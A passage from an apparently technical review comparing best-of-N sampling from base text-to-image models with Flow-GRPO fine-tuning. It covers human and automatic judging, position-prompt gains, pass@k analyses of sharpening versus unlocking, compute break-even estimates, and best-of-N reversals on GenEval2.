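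Bhatnagar also tried using the 16 images for a local search, similar to Ma and colleagues' zero-order search. He first generated four images from random noise, then three rounds of four from noise near that of the best image so far. The result was 60.6%, not clearly better than ordinary best-of-16.

### What people saw

The two judges gave opposite results on the main test. Best-of-16 scored 9.6 points lower than a single fine-tuned image with the detector alone, but 2.0 points higher with the vision-language judge alone. Bhatnagar therefore asked people to judge two images for every prompt: the picker's choice from 16 base images and one random fine-tuned image. People accepted 70.4% of the picked images and 75.9% of the fine-tuned ones, a gap of 5.5 points.

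The original plan did not include this check, so Bhatnagar repeated it with new images and a plan written before they were drawn. The gap was 6.5 points (95% interval 2.0 to 11.1). In a third check, which tested the perfect picker, labellers judged the images it had chosen and then looked for correct images themselves among the first eight for each prompt.

The table shows the share of picked base images that people accepted minus the share of fine-tuned images they accepted, in percentage points. A negative number means fine-tuning did better. Position prompts ask for one object to be left of, right of, above or below another.

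| Picker and number of base images | All 398 prompts | 319 without a position | 79 with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model, 16 (first check) | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| Vision-language model, 16 (second check) | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| Larger vision-language model, 16 | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| Automatic judges, 8 | −9.3 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| Automatic judges, 32 | −4.8 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
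| A person, 8 | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

Separating the prompts that specify a position from those that don't gives a much clearer result than any of the overall comparisons. For prompts without a position, a person found a correct image among the first three base images 76.2% of the time, and one fine-tuned image was correct 75.9% of the time. One fine-tuned image was correct for 92% of the prompts with a position, while a person found a correct image among eight base images for only 52%. Better selection can't close that gap, because none of the eight images was correct for 38 of the 79 position prompts.

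The order was reversed on prompts that specify numbers for two kinds of object, such as three books and four bottles. In both checks, people judged best-of-16 correct 18 percentage points more often than the fine-tuned model. Bhatnagar suggests this may be because each training prompt specified a number for only one kind of object, but did not test this explanation.

The average over all prompts therefore depends on the share of prompts that specify a position, which was 20% in this test and is 18% in GenEval. Given the results of the first check, the overall gap would disappear if only about 6% of the prompts specified a position.

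The last row of the table needs more caution than the others. A labeller who rejected the first base image saw more images for the same prompt until one was acceptable, so the base model had up to eight chances to benefit from a mistake. The labellers rejected about 740 of these additional images. If they wrongly accepted another 15 or so, an error rate of about 2%, then about 15 prompts would wrongly count as successes and the base model's score would be almost four points too high. The same error rate would add less than half a point to the fine-tuned model's score, because it had only one image per prompt. This could change the overall tie, but not the 40-point difference on position prompts.

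### Why the automatic judges disagree

Human labels make it possible to measure each judge's errors separately for the two kinds of image. The table shows the results of the first check.

| Images that the judge passes | Detector judge | Vision-language judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct best-of-16 images | 78.9% | 95.0% |
| Correct fine-tuned images | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Wrong best-of-16 images | 13.6% | 34.7% |
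| Wrong fine-tuned images | 9.4% | 18.8% |
| Reported difference (people: −5.5 points) | −10.8 points | +0.5 points |

The detector judge inflates the gap because it rejects more of the base model's correct images than of the fine-tuned model's. Most of the extra rejections come from its colour check, which uses the same CLIP classifier as the GenEval reward, so the fine-tuned model may have learned to paint objects in colours that this classifier recognises easily. When Bhatnagar replaced the classifier with one trained elsewhere, the judge still passed more of the correct fine-tuned images on prompts with colours, and the difference fell only from about 23 points to 21 in the first check and 13 in the second. The bias must therefore come partly from the method of naming each detected object's colour.

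Object size does not explain the bias. Both judges pass images with large objects more often, but the fine-tuned model draws smaller objects, which cover an average of 17% of the image, compared with 30% for the base model.

The vision-language judge hides the gap because it passes too many of the wrong images that the picker selects. About 29.6% of the best-of-16 images were wrong, and the judge passed 34.7% of those, which added 10.3 points to the best-of-16 score. The judge's mistakes on fine-tuned images added only 4.5 points to their score. This 5.8-point difference is slightly larger than the entire gap that people found.

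Picking the best of N images favors wrong images whose errors the picker overlooks. Suppose a vision-language model overlooks the errors in 10% of wrong images, and all 16 candidates for a prompt are wrong. The chance that the model passes at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, and a picker that overlooks the same errors will choose an image that passes. A judge that also overlooks them would then pass 81% of the picks, even though it catches 90% of random wrong images.

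The picker and the judge come from different families, but both contain a Qwen3 language model, so they might share weaknesses. Bhatnagar therefore repeated the judging with Idefics3-8B, whose language model is Llama 3.1. This judge also passed a larger share of the wrong picks (32%) than of the wrong fine-tuned images (18%). A judge from the same family as the original but four times as large passed 33% and 15%, respectively. Using a larger or unrelated vision-language model as the judge reduces the problem at best.

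Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate What You SHIP*, found a similar effect when a system decides which images to release. In a test on GenEval2 with 16 images from a FLUX model, 31.0% of the released images were wrong when they set the acceptance threshold on all the candidates. Setting it on the images that the search selected cut this to 16.2%. Even without search, changing the automatic judge changed the benchmark's results in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026), a study of counting.

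Requiring both judges to agree, as Bhatnagar's plan did, removes most of the wrong passes but keeps the detector's bias. On the images from the first check, this rule gave a gap of 10.1 points, nearly twice the gap measured from human labels. The human labels are better evidence here, and the overall gap based on them is about six points.

### Prompts that only one model solves

Expressing the benefit of fine-tuning as a number of base images assumes that enough base images will eventually match the fine-tuned model. Bhatnagar tested this by generating up to 128 images per prompt with each model, and people checked every prompt that only one model seemed to solve. Both models solved 362 prompts and neither solved 13. The fine-tuned model alone solved 20, and the base model alone solved 3.

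The base model then got 896 more attempts at each of the 20 prompts, for a total of 1,024 per prompt, and solved 10 of the prompts. Eight of the other ten specify both a position and unusual colours, as in a black oven right of a blue banana.

The base model may be able to get even these ten prompts right. If it succeeded 0.3% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no correct image in 1,024 attempts. People also checked only the images that both judges had passed, so they may have missed some correct ones. But generating 1,024 images takes half an hour on an A100, so search is not a realistic substitute for fine-tuning on these prompts.

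The count of 20 depends partly on how people judge colours. Two labellers disagreed about five prompts, mostly over questions such as whether a cut watermelon is pink. After agreeing on written rules, they counted 20 prompts that only the fine-tuned model solved and 5 that only the base model solved.

### Comparison with a reward tilt

We can use the reward-tilted distribution to estimate, in theory, how many base images it takes to match one fine-tuned image. If the reward is 1 for a correct image and 0 for a wrong one, the tilt multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/λ) for every prompt. When the base model's probability of success, q, is small, the tilted model succeeds with probability about exp(1/λ)·q, and a perfect picker with N base images succeeds with probability about N·q. For such prompts, it therefore takes about exp(1/λ) base images to match one image from the tilted model.

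Bhatnagar compared this prediction with the results for the base model at its usual guidance scale. On average, fine-tuning multiplied the odds of a correct image by about six, but the factor varied far more between prompts than chance would explain, and it was larger on prompts where the base model was weak. If the factor were six for every prompt, the fine-tuned model would be correct 61.5% of the time and have an exchange rate of 4.5, but the measured values were 68.0% and 7.2.

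The fine-tuned model improved more on hard prompts than a uniform tilt would allow. This is consistent with the theory because training stopped before the optimum and the reward gave partial credit. Flow-GRPO's path penalty can also move the optimum away from the tilted distribution.

### Where in the sampling path the gain arises

Because both models can start from the same noise, Bhatnagar could begin an image with one model and finish it with the other. The test ran the ordinary deterministic sampler for 40 steps on 33 prompts where fine-tuning had helped a lot.

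Using the fine-tuned model for the first 8 steps and the base model for the other 32 kept 89% of the gain, while the reverse order kept only 30%. The fine-tuned model needed 3.5 steps on average to secure half of its gain, when t was still about 0.97 and the image was almost pure noise.

Guidance also helps images match their prompts, but it acts later than fine-tuning. Switching it off after eight steps kept only 36% of its benefit. The early effect of fine-tuning fits Flow-GRPO's design, whose noise and KL penalty both allow the most change at the start. It also helps explain the large gain on positions, because the early steps set the layout.

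Fine-tuning apparently often leads to a new layout instead of correcting the old one. Starting from the same noise, the fine-tuned model produced a correct image in 51.7% of the cases where the base model had failed, and failed in 7.7% of the cases where the base model had succeeded. If fine-tuning worked mainly by repairing images that were almost right, failed images that came closer to passing would be expected to pass more often after fine-tuning. But one judge's score for a failed image did not predict whether the other judge would pass the fine-tuned version.

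### Variety and image quality

Flow-GRPO's KL penalty did not preserve all of the base model's variety. For 32 images generated from one prompt, the Vendi Score, which estimates the number of distinct images in a set, was 3.1 with the fine-tuned model and 4.3 with the base model. The base model scored 4.9 at the guidance scale from which fine-tuning started.

Some of that loss could come from the fine-tuned model making fewer wrong images, so Bhatnagar also compared sets of eight correct ones. A set counted as 2.2 different images with the fine-tuned model and 2.6 with the base model. This gives a designer who wants several usable versions of a scene some reason to prefer search, even where both methods are equally accurate.

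The best-of-N and fine-tuned images had almost the same average LAION aesthetic score, about 5.4, so by this measure neither method damaged the look of the images. People judged only whether an image matched its prompt, not its quality.

### Other models and rewards

Bhatnagar repeated the main comparison with a DiffusionNFT checkpoint and with FLUX.1-dev, a second base model with its own Flow-GRPO adapter. The base columns for DiffusionNFT refer to the same Stable Diffusion model as before.

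| Fine-tuned model | One base image | One fine-tuned image | Exchange rate, perfect picker | Best-of-16 minus fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | 41.2% | 68.0% | 7.5 | −9.3 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DiffusionNFT | 41.2% | 63.5% | 5.2 | −4.7 points |
| FLUX.1-dev, Flow-GRPO | 46.0% | 70.3% | 6.4 | −8.1 points |

The DiffusionNFT model needs no guidance, so it takes 0.90 seconds per image, about half as long as the others. On FLUX.1-dev, the gap was 29 points on position prompts and 3 points on the rest, which matches the earlier pattern. Again, the vision-language judge alone showed no gap. No person checked the FLUX images, so the size of that gap is less certain.

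Two other public Flow-GRPO checkpoints gave different results. One, from another group, was 10.9 points ahead of best-of-16. The other, trained without a KL penalty, was 0.7 points behind. It kept most of its lead on positions but did worse on everything else. The two runs may differ in more than the penalty, so comparing them doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

Search did better with a strong practical picker. Bhatnagar also tested a Flow-GRPO checkpoint trained to write text, which wrote the requested words correctly in 57.5% of its images, compared with 32.8% for the base model. The training reward compares the text in an image with the request. The base model caught up at 5.6 images when this reward was the picker, but did not catch up within 32 images with the general vision-language picker. These results come from a single automatic judge.

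All the object prompts use GenEval's templates, which may favour a model trained on that wording. Bhatnagar cites other work in which Flow-GRPO models trained on GenEval lost accuracy on reworded prompts and generalised poorly to complex spatial relations. The advantage on positions could therefore be smaller for prompts that people write themselves.

### When training takes less computation

Best-of-16 takes 28.7 seconds per prompt on an A100, including 0.04 seconds per image for the picker. One fine-tuned image takes 1.75 seconds, so it saves about 27 seconds. If training takes H GPU-hours, or 3,600·H seconds, the two methods have used equal amounts of computation after

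M = 3,600·H / (28.7 − 1.75)

prompts. For H = 1,000, this is about 134,000.

According to the owner of the Flow-GRPO code, training the GenEval model took about 2,000 GPU-hours on A800s. If we count these as A100 hours, the method breaks even after 267,000 prompts. Choi and colleagues reached the same GenEval score of 0.95 in about 90 hours on the faster H100. Even if each of those hours equals three on an A100, their method would break even after about 36,000 prompts.

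If the search uses less compute, a fine-tuned model has to serve more prompts to make up for its training. Bhatnagar tried stopping all 16 images early, having the picker compare the rough previews, and finishing only the best. Stopping at step 16 of 40 and finishing two images was as accurate as full best-of-16 and took 15.1 seconds. Compared with this search, a fine-tuned model would have to serve about 270,000 prompts to make up for each 1,000 GPU-hours of training. However, Bhatnagar identified this setting only after seeing the test results. The setting chosen in advance, which stopped at step 8 and finished one image, lost 7.2 points on the test prompts, compared with only 1.2 on the prompts used to choose it.

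The calculation also changes when a person picks the image. On prompts without a position, someone who looks at up to three base images and stops at the first correct one would need 1.6 images on average. The extra images take about one second of computation per prompt, so fine-tuning would need roughly 3.4 million prompts to save the 1,000 GPU-hours used for training. This leaves out the person's time, which could easily matter more than the computation. On position prompts, there is no break-even point at equal accuracy within the tested range, because even the best of 32 base images was correct far less often than one fine-tuned image.

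## Which skills fine-tuning adds and which it makes more reliable

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score by making rare successes frequent, or by enabling the model to produce correct images for prompts where the base model almost never succeeded. Search can replace fine-tuning much more easily in the first case, because the base model already produces some correct images. Zhang and Liu separated the two kinds of gain for each skill in the public Flow-GRPO version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using GenEval's 553 official prompts, none of which appeared in training.

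### Sharpening and unlocking

The measurements use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k images for a prompt is correct. This equals the accuracy of best-of-k with a perfect picker. If m of n stored images are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where the fraction is the share of all sets of k images that contain no correct one.

Zhang and Liu generated 32 images per prompt with each model, using the same starting noises and a deterministic sampler. They scored the images with GenEval's detector, which was also used to compute the training reward. An image passed only if it had exactly the requested number of each object, whereas GenEval's official rule usually allows extra ones.

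They call a gain sharpening if fine-tuning makes existing successes more frequent, and unlocking if it solves prompts on which the base model failed in all 32 attempts. The table lists the signs of each. In the table, k* is the smallest k at which the base model's pass@k reaches the fine-tuned model's pass@1. It is therefore the number of base-model samples needed to match one fine-tuned sample, assuming a perfect picker that always finds a successful sample if there is one.

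| Measurement | Sharpening | Unlocking |
|---|---|---|
| k* | Small | Not reached within 32 |
| pass@32 | Barely changes | Rises |
| Prompts with no base success | Stay unsolved | Become solvable |
| Success rate after fine-tuning | Follows the base model's rate | Does not depend on it |

A skill counts as sharpened if k*, the number of base images needed to match one fine-tuned image, is at most 32 and pass@32 rises by no more than 0.02. It counts as unlocked if k* is above 32, and as mixed otherwise. The base model might still be able to solve a prompt that it has failed 32 times.

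### Results for six skills

| Skill | Base pass@1 | Fine-tuned pass@1 | k* | Base pass@32 | Fine-tuned pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.84 | 0.98 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.94 | 8 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.89 | 5 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Two coloured objects | 0.37 | 0.79 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Position | 0.16 | 0.94 | over 128 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

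Fine-tuning made the first four skills more reliable and added the position skill. The result for two coloured objects was mixed. Under GenEval's official rule, that skill would also count as made more reliable, because the only fault in several of the base model's failures was an extra object, which the rule allows.

The base model solved 347 of the 353 prompts for the four sharpened skills within 32 attempts. The remaining six are too few to tell whether fine-tuning could have added anything new, but the results do show how many attempts the base model needs to match fine-tuning on these skills.

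To estimate how much of the gain from fine-tuning could be recovered by search, Zhang and Liu credited each prompt with the lower of the base model's pass@8 and the fine-tuned model's success rate. Picking the best of 8 base images recovered 41% of the gain on position and 90% on the other five skills. With 32 images, it recovered 63% and 97%. The same detector both picks and grades the images, so a practical picker would recover less.

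With 128 images per prompt, the base model scored 0.89 on position, below the fine-tuned model's 0.94 with one image. The base model's score was still rising by about eight points with each doubling, so 256 images might be enough to match the fine-tuned model. Of the 31 position prompts that the base model missed in 32 attempts, it solved 20 within 128. "Unlocked" therefore describes what a user can realistically find by sampling, not a fixed limit of the base model.

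A separate Flow-GRPO model, trained to write text in images, showed gains in both reliability and skill on 200 new prompts. Its pass@1 rose from 0.19 to 0.64, a rate the base model needed 12 images per prompt to match. Its pass@32 rose from 0.79 to 0.97, and it wrote 37 of the 42 texts that the base model failed to write correctly in 32 attempts.

### Why position is different

The clearest evidence for unlocking is in the table, which groups prompts by how often the base model succeeded and gives the fine-tuned model's success rate for each group.

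| Base successes in 32 attempts | Position | Other five skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 1–2 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 3–8 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 9–16 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

On position prompts, the success rate after fine-tuning hardly depends on the base model's success rate. On the 31 prompts in the top row, the base model succeeded in only 1.4% of 128 attempts. Fine-tuning raised this to 93%, a several-hundredfold increase in the odds of success. For position prompts with 9 to 16 base successes, the odds rose only about thirtyfold. This agrees with Bhatnagar's finding that a uniform reward tilt can't explain the gains.

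An image for a position prompt is correct if it shows both objects in the right arrangement. Fine-tuning raised the share of images with each object exactly once from 40% to 96%. Among those images, the share with the right arrangement rose from 39% to 98%. On the 31 prompts without an early success, the base model drew both objects in 28% of its 128 images and arranged them correctly in 5% of those.

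The base model seems to default to familiar scenes instead of the requested layout. For "a dog right of a tie", it usually draws a dog wearing a tie, and for "a book above a laptop", it draws a book lying on the laptop. The fine-tuned model draws the two objects apart on a plain background, but with nearly the same composition from every starting noise.

Variety fell on the other skills too. On a set of 200 prompts, the average distance between images of the same prompt fell from 0.36 to 0.24. Among correct images alone, it fell from 0.34 to 0.24, so the drop isn't mainly due to having fewer failed images.

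### Reweighting and shared parameters

Zhang and Liu attribute the two kinds of gain to what Flow-GRPO can learn within a single prompt and what it can carry over from other prompts.

For each prompt, the method learns only from differences between the images in a group. For position prompts, GenEval's training reward is 1 for a correct image, 0.75 if both objects are present but in the wrong arrangement, and 1/3 if one object is missing or appears twice. If no image in the group has the right arrangement, the update can favour images with both objects, but it contains no information about where to put them.

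If a prompt's success rate is p, a group of 24 images contains no success with probability (1 − p)²⁴. This is under 2% at the base model's average success rate of 16% on position prompts, but 71% at a rate of 1.4%. Training can't increase exploration, because the sampler fixes the amount of noise. Reweighting a prompt's own images would therefore be a slow way to solve the hardest position prompts.

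But all prompts share the same weights. An update on prompt c changes the log-probability of a sampling path τ′ for another prompt c′ by approximately

η·∇_θ log p_θ(τ′ | c′)ᵀ·∇_θ J(c)

where η is the learning rate and J(c) is the training objective for prompt c. If the model fails on both prompts for the same reason, the two gradients should point in similar directions, and a success on one prompt also helps the other.

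On this account, unlocking a skill requires a failure that many prompts share, some successes to learn from, and enough such prompts in training. Position meets all three conditions. Position prompts made up 41% of the prompts drawn in training and 62% of the distinct ones.

Position also had the most room to improve, so we can't tell from the public model which of these factors mattered most. The pairing of sharpening with reweighting is also less clear because every test prompt was new, so even the sharpened skills must have improved through shared weights. Training included no one-object prompts, yet pass@1 on them rose from 0.84 to 0.98. Zhang and Liu acknowledge that gains on new prompts don't separate the two mechanisms, and they did not measure whether the gradients align.

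### The run without a KL penalty

If this account is right, success on other prompts should not correct failures that come from how the base model interprets a particular word, and the KL penalty should preserve them.

For the prompt "a purple bear", the base model drew a purple toy, which the detector labeled as a teddy bear, so all 32 images failed. The Flow-GRPO model trained with a KL penalty also scored 0 out of 32. The public model trained without the penalty drew the animal and scored 32. On "a brown orange", removing the penalty raised the score from 0 to 31, with images of a dried slice. Both runs unlocked position, with a pass@1 of 0.94 with the penalty and 0.92 without it.

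These results fit the prediction, but some of the improvement is only better agreement with the detector, since a purple toy bear is a reasonable answer to the prompt. The model without the penalty also got worse on prompts where the model with the penalty had improved. It drew "a white sandwich" correctly once in 32 attempts, compared with 9 times for the base model and 27 for the model with the penalty. All the images from the model without the penalty had the same pale background.

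The two models' average scores differed by less than 0.01, but their success rates differed by more than 0.1 on 117 of the 553 prompts, with each model ahead on some of them. Some of these gaps could come from other differences between the two training runs.

### Training with some objects left out

To see when each kind of gain appears, Zhang and Liu trained their own models on one GPU and left 20 of GenEval's 80 object classes out of the training prompts. A short run on all the skills, using 14,000 images, raised pass@1 from 0.51 to 0.56 on official prompts not seen in training. Generating two images per prompt with the base model could match that gain on every skill. On prompts where the base model had no successes, the tuned model reached a success rate of only 0.02.

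A longer run used only position prompts for training. In the table, "practised" means both objects appeared in training, and "new" means neither did. The "unsolved" columns cover only the 30 prompts that the base model failed in all 32 attempts, of which 13 have practised objects and 17 have new ones. All values are average success rates for a single image.

| Training images | Practised, all | Practised, unsolved | New, all | New, unsolved |
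|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 26,000 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 44,000 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 64,000 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 78,000 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 95,000 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Fine-tuning sharpened existing skills first and unlocked new ones later, mainly for practised objects. Arithmetic partly explains this order. If fine-tuning doubled the odds on a prompt with a 1.5% success rate, the rate would rise only to about 3%, which is hard to detect in 32 attempts. But this can't explain the later rise to 45%, because even a tenfold increase in the odds would raise the rate only to 13%.

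The run used each training prompt about once, so it had little opportunity to reweight the images of any one prompt. After 78,000 images, the model scored 0.53 both on prompts from its training set and on new prompts with the same objects, which is good evidence that it learned through shared weights. However, prompts with one practised and one new object improved about as slowly as those with two new ones, so what the model learned was partly tied to the objects and was not simply a general rule for "left of".

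These results come from one training run with small groups of prompts, and progress stopped after 78,000 images for unknown reasons. Bhatnagar's results suggest that performance on new objects can catch up in a longer run. On 19 position prompts with objects that GenEval's detector can't recognise, the public Flow-GRPO model succeeded 92% of the time and the base model 22%.

### Why the averages are 31 and 7.5

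In Zhang and Liu's test, one image from the fine-tuned model matched the best of 31 images from the base model, averaged over all of GenEval's prompts. Bhatnagar's figure for the same fine-tuned model was 7.5 base images. Both tests used a perfect picker, which always selects the best image.

The prompts probably explain most of the difference. The fine-tuned model succeeds 91% of the time on GenEval's prompts, and by the time the base model nears that rate, extra images help little. On Bhatnagar's harder prompts, the target is only 68%, which the base model reaches while extra images are still raising its success rate quickly. On the part of that test that uses GenEval's six prompt types with new objects, the fine-tuned model succeeded 93% of the time and the exchange rate was 22.4. The 95% interval for that exchange rate, 10.5 to more than 32, includes 31.

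The judges differed too. Zhang and Liu used the detector used in the training reward as the judge, which favours the fine-tuned model and so raises the number of base images needed. In Bhatnagar's test, the exchange rate was 6.3 with the detector judge alone and 4.0 with the vision-language judge alone.

Other differences in the set-up matter less. Using GenEval's official pass rule changes the figure from 31 to 30. The base model's guidance scale has little effect on the exchange rate. Both tests have a similar share of position prompts.

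Neither average describes a typical skill. With about 31 images per prompt, the base model solves roughly 97% of the GenEval prompts that don't specify a position, while the fine-tuned model solves 91% with one image. In the average, this lead offsets the base model's shortfall on position. Bhatnagar's average combines a rate of 3.9 for prompts without a position with a rate above 32 for prompts with one. The two studies therefore agree much more closely on separate skills than their averages suggest.

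### Gains that shrink or reverse with more images

These exchange rates compare many base images with one fine-tuned image. Wang and Ying instead generated the same number of images from both models, up to 128 per prompt, and used the evaluation metric to select the best image from each. They tested several fine-tuning methods on prompts harder than those used in training.

When the models were trained on PickScore and tested with HPSv2, fine-tuning kept about the same advantage at every N. On long texts, the advantage shrank as N grew but remained positive, and on GenEval2 it reversed. The table shows GenEval2 scores for the best of N images.

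| Model | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 32 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, with guidance | 0.180 | 0.337 | 0.568 | 0.685 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.235 | 0.373 | 0.566 | 0.666 |
| GRPO-Guard | 0.240 | 0.364 | 0.545 | 0.644 |
| Base model, without guidance | 0.100 | 0.238 | 0.481 | 0.606 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.183 | 0.299 | 0.468 | 0.561 |
| Advantage Weighted Matching | 0.204 | 0.324 | 0.491 | 0.581 |

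To explain the reversal, Wang and Ying compare the models' reward quantiles. Let Q(u) be the reward that a share u of a model's images fall below. The expected reward of the best of N images is

∫₀¹ Q(u)·N·u^(N−1) du

The expected reward of the best of N images weights every reward quantile equally at N = 1, but puts 99.9% of the weight on the top 5% of images at N = 128. Suppose a base model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and fine-tuning makes every image score 0.7. A single fine-tuned image then scores higher than the base model's average of 0.5. But the best of N base images has an expected reward of N/(N + 1), which reaches 0.75 at N = 3, while generating more fine-tuned images doesn't raise the best score above 0.7.

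Fine-tuning had a similar effect on GenEval2, raising typical scores but lowering the highest ones. The highest scores fell most clearly on the most complex prompts. With one image per prompt, the fine-tuned models did about as well as the base model on these prompts, but at N = 128 all four did worse.

In the main test, the same model picked and judged the images, so some high scores may reflect its errors. However, both the base and fine-tuned models benefited from the selection, and the reversal also appeared when one vision-language model picked the images and another judged them. Shorter training did not prevent the reversal either, as an earlier Flow-GRPO checkpoint with a GenEval score of 0.88 fell behind the base model at N = 4.

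Zhang and Liu found no such loss on GenEval, where pass@32 rose or stayed level on every skill. GenEval's prompts use the same templates as the training prompts, while GenEval2 tests combinations that training did not cover. Flow-GRPO can therefore enable a model to arrange two objects and still make its rare successes on more complex scenes less likely.

Changing the training objective can prevent much of this loss. Wang and Ying propose Quantile Utility Policy Optimization (QUPO), which maximises a weighted sum of the expected best-of-k rewards for k from 1 to 16. It replaces Flow-GRPO's advantage with a measure of how much each image raises the best reward in a set. For example, in a group of four images with yes-or-no rewards and k = 3, a correct image has an advantage of 1 if it is the only success and 0 if another image is also correct. Rare successes therefore influence training more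 than common ones.

On GenEval2, QUPO scored 0.229 with one image and 0.700 with the best of 128, higher than the base model in both cases. On GenEval, it scored 0.88, compared with 0.91 for Flow-GRPO with the same training budget. QUPO's images were still less varied than the base model's, so a model can lose some variety and still do well when the best of many images is chosen, as long as it keeps producing the rare images that score highest.
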